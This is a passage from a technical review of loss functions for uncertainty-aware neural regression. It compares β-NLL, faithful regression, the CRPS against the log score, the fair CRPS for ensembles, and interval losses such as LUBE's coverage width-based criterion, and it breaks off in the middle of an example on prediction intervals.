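In the code that the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems provides, this takes two lines. With brackets $\lfloor\cdot\rfloor$ around the part that training treats as fixed, the loss is

$$L_\beta = \lfloor \sigma^{2\beta} \rfloor \left(\tfrac12\log\sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

and the gradients become

$$\frac{\partial L_\beta}{\partial\mu} = \frac{\mu-y}{\sigma^{2-2\beta}}, \qquad \frac{\partial L_\beta}{\partial\sigma^2} = \frac{\sigma^2-(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^{4-2\beta}}.$$

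The weight has to stay fixed. If training could also change it, then at $\beta = 1$ the loss would be $\tfrac12\sigma^2\log\sigma^2$ plus half the squared error, which is lowest at a variance of 0.37 whatever the data. As a fixed number, the weight changes only how strongly each example pulls. For the two hours above, the forces on the mean are:

| Loss | Heat-wave evening (error 1, variance 1) | Mild night (error 0.01, variance 0.0001) |
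|---|---|---|
| NLL ($\beta = 0$) | 1 | 100 |
| β-NLL, $\beta = 0.25$ | 1 | 10 |
| β-NLL, $\beta = 0.5$ | 1 | 1 |
| β-NLL, $\beta = 1$ | 1 | 0.01 |

At $\beta = 1$, the gradient for the mean is the same as under squared error. At 0.5, the value that Seitzer and colleagues recommend, the two hours produce gradients of equal size. The same is true under the CRPS, where each gradient has a magnitude of 0.68. Because the weight depends on the input and not on the outcome, the best mean and variance for each input stay the same, provided the network is flexible enough to produce them. But the value of $L_\beta$ no longer measures the quality of the forecasts, so the ordinary NLL is a better measure for monitoring training.

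With $\beta = 0.5$ the network fitted the sine curve without difficulty. Seitzer and colleagues then tested several losses on two simulated robotics tasks, predicting how an object slides along a line and how it moves when a robot arm handles it. They also used twelve standard regression datasets from the public UCI repository. In the table, error means root mean squared error, and a higher log-likelihood is better. The last two columns count the UCI datasets on which each loss was the best or statistically indistinguishable from the best.

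| Loss | Sliding object: error | Log-likelihood | Robot arm: error | Log-likelihood | UCI: best error | UCI: best likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 0.0192 | 8.0 | 0.00163 | 18.7 | 5 | 3 |
| β-NLL, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.0064 | 9.3 | 0.00096 | 24.7 | 7 | 5 |
| β-NLL, $\beta = 1$ | 0.0074 | 6.6 | 0.00102 | 21.3 | 9 | 2 |
| Squared error | 0.0068 | – | 0.00103 | – | 12 | – |
| Student-t | 0.0155 | 11.3 | 0.00117 | 30.4 | 5 | 10 |

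On both robotics tasks, β-NLL with β = 0.5 cut the error by 40% or more compared with the NLL and also improved the likelihood. The UCI results are more mixed. On the energy data the error fell from 2.25 to 1.12, but on the yacht data, which has only 308 examples, it rose from 1.22 to 2.35. Squared error was the best or tied for best on all twelve datasets, so β-NLL is often somewhat less accurate than squared error.

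More accurate means did not always bring better likelihoods either. When Seitzer and colleagues estimated distances from photographs of rooms, β-NLL with β = 0.5 lowered the error slightly, from 0.385 to 0.379, but the log-likelihood fell from −4.5 to −7.5. β-NLL is very easy to try, but the case for it is therefore strongest when the ordinary NLL has clearly made the mean less accurate.

### Heavier tails and priors on the variance

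The Student-t models in the table had lower accuracy than β-NLL on the robotics tasks but higher likelihoods. The Student-t distribution is a bell curve with heavier tails. It results from averaging Gaussians with the same mean and different variances, so it suits a network that is unsure of the variance. With scale $s$ and $\nu$ degrees of freedom, which control how heavy the tails are, the loss is

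$$\tfrac12\log s^2 + \frac{\nu+1}{2}\log\left(1+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\nu s^2}\right),$$

apart from terms that depend only on $\nu$.

The Student-t loss penalizes underestimating the spread less than the Gaussian loss does. If the squared error is 1 and there are four degrees of freedom, the best value of $s^2$ is 1 under both losses. A value ten times too small adds 1.4 to the Student-t loss and 3.3 to the Gaussian loss. A value ten times too large adds about 0.7 to either. This fits Seitzer and colleagues' conjecture that Student-t models achieve better likelihoods because they allow for error in the estimated variance.

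But the Student-t loss does not restore the influence of badly fitted examples. Its force on the mean is

$$\frac{(\nu+1)\,|y-\mu|}{\nu s^2+(y-\mu)^2}.$$

When $s^2$ equals the squared error, the Student-t loss's pull on the mean is again one divided by the error, whatever the degrees of freedom. The heat-wave evening and the mild night therefore pull with forces of 1 and 100, as under the Gaussian NLL. That would explain why the Student-t models were among the most accurate on only five UCI datasets, no more than the plain NLL. A user who mainly needs the probabilities may still prefer the Student-t models.

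*Variational Variance* (2020), as Stirn and colleagues describe it, places a prior distribution on the precision, which is one divided by the variance, and adds a penalty to the loss when the network's estimate departs from that prior. A well-chosen prior keeps the variance away from very small values, which make training unstable, and very large ones, which hide a bad mean. In Seitzer and colleagues' tests, one version of this method was best or tied for best on likelihood for eight of the twelve UCI datasets and on error for nine. It did particularly well on the small yacht dataset, where a prior can limit overfitting. But on the sliding-object task, the same version had the largest error of any loss, 0.028. These methods also need random sampling at every training step, and one variant roughly doubled the training time.

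### Training the mean separately

The remedy of 1994 was to learn the mean first. Nix and Weigend trained in three phases:

1. They split the data into halves A and B and trained the mean on A with squared error, stopping when the error on B was lowest.
2. They froze the mean and trained the variance output on the squared errors in B.
3. They split the data afresh, released all the weights and trained the whole network on the NLL.

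Swapping the halves in the second phase matters because a mean that has overfitted A has unusually small errors on A. By the third phase, large errors are more likely to come from noise than from a mean that has hardly begun to learn. This warm-up on squared error is still a natural thing to try first, although the user has to decide when each phase ends. The second phase alone amounts to training an error predictor.

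Stirn and colleagues remove the need for phases. Their "faithful" regression uses a network with shared layers and separate outputs for the mean and variance, and changes the gradients in two ways. It multiplies the mean's gradient by the variance, which turns it into the gradient of squared error. It also stops the variance's gradient before it reaches the shared layers. One can write the result as a single loss,

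$$\tfrac12(y-\mu)^2 + \tfrac12\log\sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\lfloor\mu\rfloor)^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

in which the variance output also treats the shared features as fixed. β-NLL at $\beta = 1$ makes only the first change, so learning the variance can still disturb the shared layers. With both changes, the weights that determine the mean receive exactly the same updates as in a network without a variance output. Given the same starting weights and the same order of examples, the two means are identical at every step.

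On the UCI data for naval engines, with outcomes rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, the NLL gave an error of 0.533, compared with 0.025 for both faithful regression and the mean-only network. β-NLL gave an error of 0.159 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 0.026 at $\beta = 1$. Across eleven UCI datasets, faithful regression was best or tied for best on accuracy and likelihood in all eleven, and on calibration in eight. However, the likelihood and calibration comparisons favored faithful regression because Stirn and colleagues first excluded any model with a significantly worse mean.

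On the Boston housing data, for example, the excluded NLL model had a log-likelihood of −2.0 per example, compared with −17.4 for the faithful one, and its calibration error was a third as large. A likely reason is overfitting, where the mean follows the training outcomes too closely and the variance is then fitted to errors that are too small. Faithful training protects the mean but doesn't prevent this, because it measures the errors on the same data used to train the mean.

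As Stirn and colleagues acknowledge, the guarantee also prevents the mean from ever being more accurate than the mean-only network's. In one of their tests, predicting how well a gene-silencing tool works from the RNA sequence it targets, β-NLL at 0.5 had an error of 0.286, compared with 0.294 for both the mean-only and faithful networks. Learning the variance evidently helped the mean a little in that test.

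Seitzer and colleagues tested another way of separating the two outputs, which uses a squared-error loss to train the standard deviation to match the absolute error. This method severely underestimated the spread. Some underestimation is expected because the loss is lowest when the predicted standard deviation equals the mean absolute error, which for a Gaussian is about 80% of the true standard deviation.

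More recent work only partly separates the training of the mean and the variance. In *CAAL*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) estimate properties of air-pollution particles that are expensive to measure or simulate, and use the network's uncertainty to choose which cases to label next. Their loss adds squared error for the mean to 0.1 times the NLL, with the mean held fixed in the NLL term. Learning the variance therefore can't change the mean output directly, but it does affect the shared layers. They argue that fully blocking this effect, as faithful regression does, stops the shared features from adapting to the noise.

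With their rule for choosing cases, networks trained with this loss explained 76% of the variation in the target, compared with 74% for faithful regression, 73% for the NLL and 71% for β-NLL at 0.5. This comparison mixes two effects, because a better uncertainty estimate also leads to a better choice of training data. When the cases were chosen at random, this loss and the NLL both explained 73%, so the gain in the first comparison may come mostly from the choice of data. Across all ten selection rules they tried, this loss was best or tied for best on five.

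*Cooperative Bayesian and variance networks disentangle aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties* (2025) cooperatively trains a Bayesian network, which represents uncertainty about its weights, to estimate the mean and a separate network to estimate the noise variance. The paper also reports better mean estimates.

### Natural parameters

It is also possible to keep the likelihood as it is and change what the network outputs. The natural parameters of a Gaussian are

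$$\eta_1 = \frac{\mu}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \eta_2 = -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}.$$

*On the Identifiability and Estimation of Causal Location-Scale Noise Models* (2022) trains a network to output these two numbers, using an exponential function to keep the second one negative. In these terms, and without the constant, the NLL is

$$-\eta_1 y - \eta_2 y^2 - \frac{\eta_1^2}{4\eta_2} - \tfrac12\log(-2\eta_2).$$

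The gradient of this loss is $\mu - y$ for the first parameter and $\mu^2+\sigma^2-y^2$ for the second, and neither is divided by the variance any more. The loss is also convex in the two outputs together, so any local minimum in them is global, although the loss can still have non-global minima in the network's weights. *Effective Bayesian Heteroscedastic Regression with Deep Neural Networks* proposes this form because it had proved more stable in regression with fixed non-linear features.

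The disadvantage of natural parameters is that neither output is the mean. It has to be computed as $-\eta_1/(2\eta_2)$, so any error in the second parameter shifts the mean as well as the variance. Natural parameters have also done badly in recent tests. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), a physics paper, compared three losses on data without noise. The ordinary NLL was the most accurate, followed by squared error and then natural parameters. In Jiang and colleagues' study, natural parameters gave the worst results of seven training methods under eight of the ten selection rules. The physics result also shows that the NLL doesn't always damage the mean, even on data where every large error must come from the network.

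### When it is right to down-weight noisy data

Dividing the squared error by the variance is appropriate when the variance measures noise. Suppose two meters record the same load, one with a standard error of 10 MW and the other with 100 MW. A plain average has a standard error of about 50 MW, much worse than the better meter alone. Weighting each reading by one over its variance reduces the standard error to 9.95 MW. Squared error weights all examples equally, so noisy ones can distort the fit where the data are good.

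Nix and Weigend found this benefit in an experiment with 1,000 examples generated from a known curve, with noise that varied with the input. They first trained the mean on squared error, after which its squared error on fresh data was 59.3% of the outcomes' variance. Training on the full NLL then reduced this to 57.0%, close to the true curve's 56.3%. The fit improved considerably where the noise was low and became slightly worse where it was high.

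Electricity prices seem to be a similar case. Cataldo (2026), in *Halo*, gave three existing forecasting networks an output for the spread and trained each on the matching likelihood. Two used β-NLL with β = 0.5, and the third used the likelihood of a Laplace distribution, whose loss uses the absolute error. The point forecasts improved in 28 of 30 comparisons across five markets and two measures of error. The average squared error fell by between 2.6% and 16.5%, depending on the network. Both exceptions came from one network on the German market.

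Cataldo suggests that electricity prices have calm and volatile periods, which give the network a real pattern of noise to learn, and that the data in Stirn and colleagues' study had no such pattern. This explanation is plausible but untested. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller gains could be chance. Cataldo also retuned the settings of the modified networks but not those of the originals. This probably matters little, since one of the networks improved by a similar amount without retuning. The results are still evidence against any general claim that learning the variance harms the mean.

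The opposite policy is to give uncertain examples more weight. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* does this for problems in which some outcomes are rare, such as estimating age from photographs with few very old people. Its loss for the mean is

$$\big(1 + w(y)\,\lfloor\sigma\rfloor\big)\cdot\tfrac12(y-\mu)^2,$$

where $w(y)$ is larger for rarer outcomes. If $w$ is 1 for both of the hours above, the heat-wave evening pulls with a force of 2 and the mild night with about 0.01. The variance has its own NLL term, in which the mean is fixed.

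On one set of photographs, the average error for rare ages fell from 13.4 years with squared error to 10.8 with this loss, and to 9.9 with an added term that shapes the network's internal features. For common ages, the loss with the added term had a slightly higher error than squared error, at 7.0 years against 6.7. Much of the gain may come from weighting rare ages more heavily rather than from using the uncertainty. An older method that weights only by rarity reached 11.5 years on the same photographs, and on a second set it did slightly better than the new loss without the added term, at 22.8 years against 23.3.

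Weighting by the outcome also changes what the network predicts. Suppose demand on a certain kind of evening is equally likely to be 1,400 or 1,600 MW. The mean is 1,500, but if the higher value has three times the weight, the best prediction under squared error is 1,550. That may suit someone who is especially worried about underestimating rare peaks, but it no longer estimates the mean. A weight that depends only on the input, like the one in β-NLL, does not have this effect.

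Down-weighting examples with high predicted variance helps when the noise is real but hurts when the network hasn't yet learned the pattern. The predicted variance alone cannot distinguish these cases. On the sliding-object task, the examples to which the NLL network assigned high variance were the most important ones, in which objects interacted.

One useful check is to train a second network of the same design on squared error alone and compare the two on the inputs with high predicted variance. If the second network is clearly more accurate there, the first has fitted a learnable pattern as noise. If both do equally badly, the cause may be noise or a pattern that neither has learned. Clean measurements can sometimes settle the question. Stirn and colleagues trained one network on clean images of handwritten digits and another on the same images with added noise. Subtracting the clean-image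 network's variances from the noisy-image network's recovered the pattern of the noise.

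## If honest losses share one optimum, why do they train different networks?

All strictly proper scores have the same best forecast, the true distribution of outcomes, but networks rarely reach it. Because training data are finite, the forecast with the lowest average loss on them is not quite the true distribution. The network is also usually limited to an assumed family of distributions, such as Gaussians, that doesn't include the true one. Some error is then unavoidable, and scores differ in which errors they penalize most.

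### Outliers, tails and the fitted spread

The table below compares the log score and the CRPS for a Gaussian forecast with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The last two columns give the slope of the loss with respect to the standard deviation. Training narrows the forecast where this slope is positive and widens it where it is negative.

| Outcome | Log score | CRPS | Slope, log score | Slope, CRPS |
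|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 13.4 | 4.4 | −24 | −0.56 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 9.4 | −99 | −0.56 |

Under the log score, one outcome at 5 widens the forecast as strongly as 24 outcomes at 0 narrow it. Under the CRPS, it offsets only about 2.4 of them, and an outcome at 10 has no more effect than one at 5. Brunzema, Hose and Trimpe (2026) show in *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* that the slopes of the CRPS with respect to the mean and the spread stay within fixed limits however extreme the outcome, while those of the log score grow without limit.

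Suppose the errors in a demand forecast have a standard deviation of 50 MW in 99% of hours and 500 MW in the other 1%, and a network can output only one Gaussian for all hours. Minimizing the expected log score gives a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 71 MW, which matches that of all the errors combined. Minimizing the expected CRPS gives 51 MW, barely above the 50 MW of typical hours. The 90% intervals cover 97% of outcomes under the log score and 90% under the CRPS.

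The CRPS fit looks better so far, and it is better if the large errors come from faulty meters, but it is worse if they are real. Errors above 250 MW occur in about 0.6% of these hours. The Gaussian fitted with the log score gives them a probability of 0.04%, and the one fitted with the CRPS gives them less than one in a million. Neither forecast is useful for planning for such hours, because a single Gaussian has the wrong shape. *Scoring rule nets* (Roordink and Hess, 2024) describes the same inflation of the variance under maximum likelihood as a reason to prefer the CRPS.

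### What the CRPS costs when data are short

For large samples drawn from a single Gaussian, fitting with the CRPS takes about 5% more examples than maximum likelihood to estimate the mean equally well, and about 24% more to estimate the standard deviation. The CRPS gives less weight to extreme outcomes, which carry a lot of information about the spread.

A flexible family of distributions is less likely to have the wrong shape, so likelihood training can do well even when scored by the CRPS. *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (2026) compared losses for a model that predicts a number digit by digit and can therefore represent almost any distribution. With exact labels and the same number of updates, likelihood training reached a CRPS of 0.2165 on test data, against 0.2197 for training on the CRPS itself. The comparison put CRPS training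 at some disadvantage, because each update used only two of the 9,999 possible thresholds, chosen at random.

The CRPS can also hide overfitting. In *Estimating Spectrum-Free Information Bounds for Generative Surrogates Beyond Conditional Collapse* (2026), a network trained for 62 passes through the data beyond its best point. Its validation log score worsened by 1.53%, but its validation CRPS worsened by only 0.18%. These percentages are not directly comparable, since the log score has no natural zero, but someone who watched only the CRPS could easily have missed the overfitting.

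### Fine-tuning tabular models under different scores

Landsgesell and colleagues tested how much the choice of score matters for TabPFN and TabICL, two pretrained networks for tabular data. Given a table of examples and a new row, each network predicts a full distribution over the row's outcome without changing its weights. Fine-tuning does change the weights, and it can use any score as its loss.

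Many of the losses they tried are energy scores with different exponents $\beta$, where $\beta = 1$ gives the CRPS. (This exponent is unrelated to the one in β-NLL.) In a toy example, one model is off by 0.1 everywhere, while another is exact except on 7% of the inputs, where it is off by 2. Both predict a single value with certainty, so the energy score is the average of the error raised to the power $\beta$, and lower is better. At $\beta = 0.2$ the second model scores better, at 0.08 against 0.63. At $\beta = 2$ it scores worse, at 0.28 against 0.01. As $\beta$ rises, the score depends less on how often a forecast is wrong and more on how far off it is.

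The detailed results are for TabPFN. Landsgesell and colleagues fine-tuned copies of one version under different losses and compared them on their own benchmark. The benchmark, described in *ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026), uses 101 regression datasets. Each is split into five parts that take turns as test data, with at most 2,400 rows for training and 600 for testing.

Training on a score often did not give the best result on that score. The copy tuned with $\beta = 0.5$ ranked among the best at every exponent tested, while copies tuned with larger exponents did not consistently lead at their own. The tuned copy that ranked best on the CRPS was trained on a different score, the continuous ranked logarithmic score, which adds up log losses over all thresholds where the CRPS adds up Brier scores. That copy's average rank was 11.1, compared with 18.2 for the untuned model.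 Tuning on squared error did improve that measure, but it cut the typical error by only about 1%.

The differences are small as well as hard to predict. In the CRPS ranking, the gaps between the top model and both the tuned and untuned versions of TabPFN were negligible by the benchmark's standard measure of effect size, even though the order was fairly consistent across datasets. Landsgesell and colleagues suggest that the loss interacts with the training budget, the model's capacity and its other settings, but their experiments do not separate these causes. They sensibly advise choosing the evaluation score to suit the decision and treating the training score as one more setting to tune.

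### Forecasts that feed on themselves

Brunzema and colleagues' experiments compare the log score with the CRPS more directly. Their networks predict how the state of a physical system changes from one moment to the next, with Gaussian noise of constant size for each variable. To predict further ahead, each network takes its own prediction as the next input, so small errors build up.

They kept the network fixed and changed only the loss. They ranked six losses on 198 combinations of a system and a metric, using 18 simulated systems, 13 of them chaotic. The table gives the average ranks of five of the losses, where 1 is best.

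| Training method | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Single steps | 3.78 | – |
| Longer segments, with the true state supplied at every step | 2.83 | 2.12 |
| Longer segments, with the network's own predictions fed back | 5.21 | 3.24 |

The sixth loss applies the log score to a pool of sampled forecasts, and its average rank was 3.83.

The CRPS beat the log score in both direct comparisons, but for different reasons. When the network took its own predictions as input, the CRPS won because training on the log score failed on all 13 chaotic systems, which put the log score last in 143 of the 198 combinations. On the five systems where that training worked, the two losses were statistically indistinguishable. The gradient of a long forecast passes back through every step and can grow at each one, so it helps to start with a loss whose gradient is bounded.

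Both losses trained without trouble in the middle row, so stability does not explain the smaller gap there. The CRPS came first in 85 of those combinations and the log score in 46. This is decent evidence for the CRPS with this kind of model, though weaker than the very small p-values suggest, because the tests treat the 198 combinations as independent. The combinations come from only 18 systems, and a network that does well on one metric tends to do well on others.

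One of the simpler systems shows a likely cause. A point moves round a closed loop, quickly in some parts and slowly in others, so about 82% of the samples come from the slow parts. The networks trained on the log score made larger errors in the fast parts and raised their estimate of the noise to cover them. The networks trained on the CRPS estimated a noise standard deviation close to the true value of 0.01.

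The results were more mixed on recordings of a real balancing robot. With the true state supplied at each step, training on the CRPS gave better one-step forecasts even by the log score, with a median of −10.7 against −8.3 (lower is better). With predictions fed back, it gave smaller errors after 100 steps, 0.021 against 0.031, but a much worse one-step log score, −0.7 against −8.0. In the simulations, the CRPS version with feedback also often had lower coverage than the sixth loss, which uses the log score. Someone who needs accurate long forecasts may accept these drawbacks.

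### Why weather models learn from small ensembles

A global weather model predicts many variables at a very large number of places, and a joint density for all of them is hard to write down. Diffusion models instead produce samples by refining random noise in many steps. Park, Nam and colleagues (2026) explain the appeal of the CRPS here in *Proper Scoring Rule-based Diffusion for Probabilistic Weather Forecasting*. A network trained with the CRPS takes the current weather and some random noise and outputs one possible future in a single pass. Repeating this with different noise gives a small ensemble of futures. The CRPS needs only samples, so training can score the ensemble directly.

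A small ensemble creates a bias, however. The CRPS subtracts half the average distance between two independent draws. If the ensemble has $M$ members and one averages over all $M^2$ pairs, $M$ of those pairs match a member with itself and have distance zero. The credit for spread is then too small by a factor of $(M-1)/M$. The fair CRPS leaves those pairs out:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}|x_m-y| \;-\; \frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{m\neq n}|x_m-x_n|.$$

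The correction matters a great deal at ensemble sizes that are practical for training. Suppose the truth is Gaussian and the members are independent Gaussian draws with the correct mean. Without the correction, the spread that minimizes the expected CRPS is 38% of the true spread for two members, 79% for eight, and 96% for fifty. With the fair CRPS, it is 100% for any ensemble of two or more.

A weakness of the fair version is that it scores zero when all members but one match the outcome exactly, no matter how far off the last one is, because that member's error and its credit for spread cancel. Greenbury, Jersakova and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems*, use an "almost fair" CRPS from weather forecasting, which slightly reduces that credit.

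Networks trained with CRPS can also overfit at longer forecast ranges. Park and colleagues trained networks to predict the weather 12 hours, one day, three days or five days ahead in a single step. At three and five days, the validation loss fell and then rose while the training loss kept falling. To reduce this overfitting, they added a second training task, in which the network predicts the same future but also receives a noisy copy of it as input. When the network makes real forecasts, this input is pure noise. For one architecture, the extra task improved the CRPS by 9% at three days and 7% at five, but by less than 1% at 12 hours.

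Greenbury and colleagues compared CRPS ensembles with flow matching, a method related to diffusion, on four simulated physical systems. The networks were about the same size and had the same computing budget. The CRPS networks were trained with eight ensemble members. The table shows the average gap between stated and actual coverage, over intervals from 5% to 95%.

| System | CRPS ensemble | Flow matching |
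|---|---|---|
| Advection–diffusion (a swirling flow that gradually smooths out) | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Navier–Stokes (a fluid driven by buoyancy) | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Gray–Scott (two reacting chemicals) | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Gross–Pitaevskii (a quantum fluid) | 0.04 | 0.24 |

The CRPS ensembles were much better on two systems and slightly worse on the other two. They also produced a sample more than forty times faster, in about 15 milliseconds rather than 650 to 715. But the loss seems to have little to do with the better coverage. Flow matching worked on compressed data, as is usual for large problems. When Greenbury and colleagues trained it on the uncompressed data, its coverage was comparable to the CRPS ensembles'.

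In some of their runs with the CRPS, coverage got worse while the validation loss kept improving. They think the networks were starting to behave as if trained on plain absolute error, which does not reward spread. So they used the interval score, averaged over several levels, to choose which stage of training to keep.

### Scoring each variable alone

Weather models and physical emulators usually add up the CRPS over all variables and places. That sum is a proper score for each variable's own distribution, but it doesn't measure how the variables depend on each other.

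Suppose demand at 6 p.m. and demand at 7 p.m. are both Gaussian with a mean of 1,400 MW and a standard deviation of 73 MW, and their correlation is 0.8. A forecast that treats the two hours as independent gets the same summed CRPS as the true distribution, but it puts the standard deviation of the two-hour total at 103 MW instead of 139 MW. An operator who used it to size a battery would underestimate the risk that demand is high in both hours.

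The log score of a joint density accounts for the correlation automatically. *Gaussian Mixture Copula Processes for Irregular Time Series* (2026) warns that replacing this score with the CRPS would remove every dependence term. Its model keeps each variable's distribution in a separate module, which can be trained with the CRPS without changing the rest of the model.

A network that produces only samples has no joint density to score, so it is usually trained with the energy score, even though that score responds only weakly to correlation. In the two-hour example, treating the hours as independent raises the expected score by only about 3%. With limited data, the network could easily fail to learn the correlation from a difference that small.

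Roordink and Hess's Conditional CRPS responds more strongly. For two outcomes, one version is

$$\mathrm{CRPS}\big(P(Y_1),\,y_1\big) + \mathrm{CRPS}\big(P(Y_2 \mid Y_1 = y_1),\,y_2\big).$$

It scores the forecast for six o'clock as usual. It then uses the actual demand at six to update the forecast for seven, and scores the updated forecast. Suppose demand is 1,500 MW at six and 1,490 MW at seven. With the correct correlation, the updated forecast for seven has a mean of 1,480 MW and a standard deviation of 44 MW, and its CRPS is 11 MW. The forecast that treats the hours as independent keeps its mean of 1,400 MW and standard deviation of 73 MW, and its CRPS is 56 MW. On average, ignoring the correlation raises this score by 25%.

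Any sum of this kind is proper. Roordink and Hess prove that it is strictly proper, for discrete or continuous distributions, if it includes a chain that scores each variable given all the earlier ones. For training, they use a version that conditions each variable on at most one other. This avoids inverting large matrices, but the proof doesn't cover it when there are three or more variables. In their experiments, Conditional CRPS often did better than maximum likelihood. But it needs a distribution whose conditional forecasts can be calculated, such as a Gaussian mixture, so it doesn't directly help the weather models that only produce samples.

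### Making the loss care about extremes

Low weight on rare outcomes is a problem when those outcomes do the most damage. Wessel and colleagues give an example that uses the log score to choose the best blend of two flawed forecasts. One is calibrated overall and has an average log score of 1.53, and the other is calibrated for extreme outcomes and scores 1.58. The best blend puts 72% of the weight on the first and scores 1.52, an improvement of 0.01 over the first alone, but it is calibrated neither overall nor for extreme outcomes.

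They tried two changes to the loss. The first adds the threshold-weighted CRPS, which counts only the Brier scores for thresholds above a chosen level, to the ordinary CRPS. With a weight of 5, those thresholds count six times as much as the rest, and the sum is still strictly proper. The second adds a penalty for miscalibration in the tail, which compares both the frequency of outcomes above the level and their distribution beyond it with the forecasts. The penalty is not a proper score, but it is zero for the true distribution, so it doesn't move the optimum if the network can represent that distribution.

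Wessel and colleagues tested both on three-day forecasts of wind speed at 124 British weather stations. They set the level at 12.5 metres per second, which about 2.5% of the winds in the training data exceeded. These are the results for their simplest model, a Gaussian cut off at zero, relative to training on the ordinary CRPS:

| Change to the loss | Tail calibration | Overall calibration | CRPS |
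|---|---|---|---|
| Tail penalty | 65% better | 187% worse | 4.8% worse |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS | 45% better | 14% worse | 0.1% worse |

The weighted score looks like a much better choice. It achieved about two thirds of the tail penalty's improvement in the tail, while worsening performance elsewhere by only a small fraction as much. The tail penalty might still suit a user who acts only on warnings of extreme wind. Both losses have a weight with no natural value, so the user has to find it by experiment.

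### The case for the log score as a common standard

There are so many scores to choose from that someone can usually find one that makes a given model look good. In *A Distribution-to-Distribution Neural Framework for Probabilistic Forecasting of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Yang, Du and Aslett (2026) argue that the log score should be the standard for both training and evaluation. Classification networks already train on it, where it is called cross-entropy, and Yang and colleagues see no reason to treat networks that predict quantities differently.

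One of their reasons is that the CRPS gives credit for near misses, so it can rank a forecast that gave the outcome no probability above one that gave it some. Suppose demand is 1,450 MW. A forecast that put all its probability on 1,440 MW has a CRPS of 10 MW. A forecast that gave 1,450 MW a probability of 20% and 1,400 MW the other 80% has a worse CRPS, 32 MW.

The log score can also be interpreted in terms of information. With base-2 logarithms, a forecast that scores one bit better than another gave the outcome twice the probability. The difference in log score between two forecasts is the same whether they predict demand or its logarithm, while the CRPS may rank them differently on the two scales. Yang and colleagues describe the log score as the only proper score whose differences do not depend on the scale.

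These are good reasons to report the log score, at least for forecasts that have a density. They are less convincing reasons to report only the log score, since a near miss costs a grid operator less than a far one.

They also don't settle which loss trains the better network. Yang and colleagues trained networks on the log score to forecast the Lorenz system, a standard three-variable example of chaos. When the observations were noisy, their better networks matched or beat an ensemble of 128 runs of the true equations at almost every forecast range. This is impressive, even though the ensemble started from a crude estimate of the initial state. But they did not train a network on the CRPS for comparison.

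*How to Train a Shallow Ensemble* (Schäfer, Kellner and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that the log score works well as a training loss. Its networks predict the energies of groups of atoms and the forces on them, and estimate uncertainty using several output layers on one shared network. Training on the log score gave better calibration than ensembles of networks with different random starting weights, and better calibration than a method that adds uncertainty to the last layer of a finished network. However, networks that used the log score for energies alone gave miscalibrated uncertainties for forces. The comparison again did not include the CRPS.

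In direct comparisons, the log score worked better with a flexible output distribution and exact labels, while the CRPS worked better with a rigid Gaussian whose errors built up over many steps. That pattern fits the theory, since a flexible family misfits the data less, which limits the influence of outliers. But very few studies support it, and the tabular results show that the best training loss can also be a score that nobody planned to evaluate. The log score is a reasonable first choice for a network that outputs a flexible density. The CRPS makes more sense when the network can only produce samples, when bad records are common, or when training on the log score keeps breaking down.

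## Why is there no agreed loss for prediction intervals?

The log score and the CRPS evaluate a whole distribution, but some networks output only the lower and upper bounds of an interval. Researchers have proposed many losses for such networks, nearly all of which aim for the narrowest intervals that cover the target share of outcomes. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026), a survey of probabilistic forecasting, describes these losses as balancing coverage against width without estimating quantiles explicitly. But this aim leaves open which 90% of the possible outcomes to cover, whether every hour needs the same coverage, and how heavily to penalize a miss.

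In the formulas below, $l_i$ and $u_i$ are the bounds for example $i$, $y_i$ is the outcome, $1-\alpha$ is the target coverage, $C$ is the actual coverage and $W$ is the average width.

### A cliff at the target

In 2011 Abbas Khosravi and colleagues introduced lower upper bound estimation (LUBE). The network has one output for each bound, and training minimizes the coverage width-based criterion (CWC):

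$$\mathrm{CWC} = W\left(1+\gamma\,e^{\eta(1-\alpha-C)}\right), \qquad \gamma=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } C<1-\alpha,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $W$ is a fraction of the range of the outcomes, and the constant $\eta$, often 50, controls how fast the penalty grows.

If the intervals reach the target coverage, the loss is their width. If they fall short by even a little, the loss more than doubles. With a target of 90% and a width of 0.165, coverage of 90.0% gives a loss of 0.165 and coverage of 89.9% gives 0.338. Over 1,000 test hours, that is a difference of one missed hour, yet intervals twice as wide that reached the target would score better than the intervals with the extra miss. Chance alone typically moves the coverage of 1,000 hours by about one percentage point, so luck can easily decide whether a method's loss more than doubles.

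The multiplication causes another problem. Pearce, Zaki and colleagues point out in *High-Quality Prediction Intervals for Deep Learning* (2018) that the loss is zero if every interval has zero width, whatever the coverage. Kabir, Khosravi and colleagues report in *Optimal Uncertainty-guided Neural Network Training* (2019) that training often ended with such zero-width intervals, and they describe two revisions. The additive version is $W+\gamma e^{\eta(1-\alpha-C)}$. The continuous version also subtracts 1 from the exponential, so that the penalty starts from zero.

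| Version | Width 0.165, coverage 90.0% | Width 0.165, coverage 89.9% | Zero width, zero coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.165 | 0.338 | 0 |
| Additive | 0.165 | 1.216 | about 10¹⁹ |
| Continuous | 0.165 | 0.216 | about 10¹⁹ |

The additive version rules out the collapse to zero width but makes the cliff higher. Only the continuous version removes both problems.

### A perfect interval with a worse score

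In *Discussion of “Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts”*, Pinson and Tastu (2014) found a flaw that smoothing the cliff does not fix. They considered outcomes between 0 and 1 with density $12(x-\tfrac12)^2$, so values near either end are common and values near the middle are rare. The correct central 90% interval runs from 0.017 to 0.983. It covers exactly 90% of outcomes, so its CWC is its width, 0.966.

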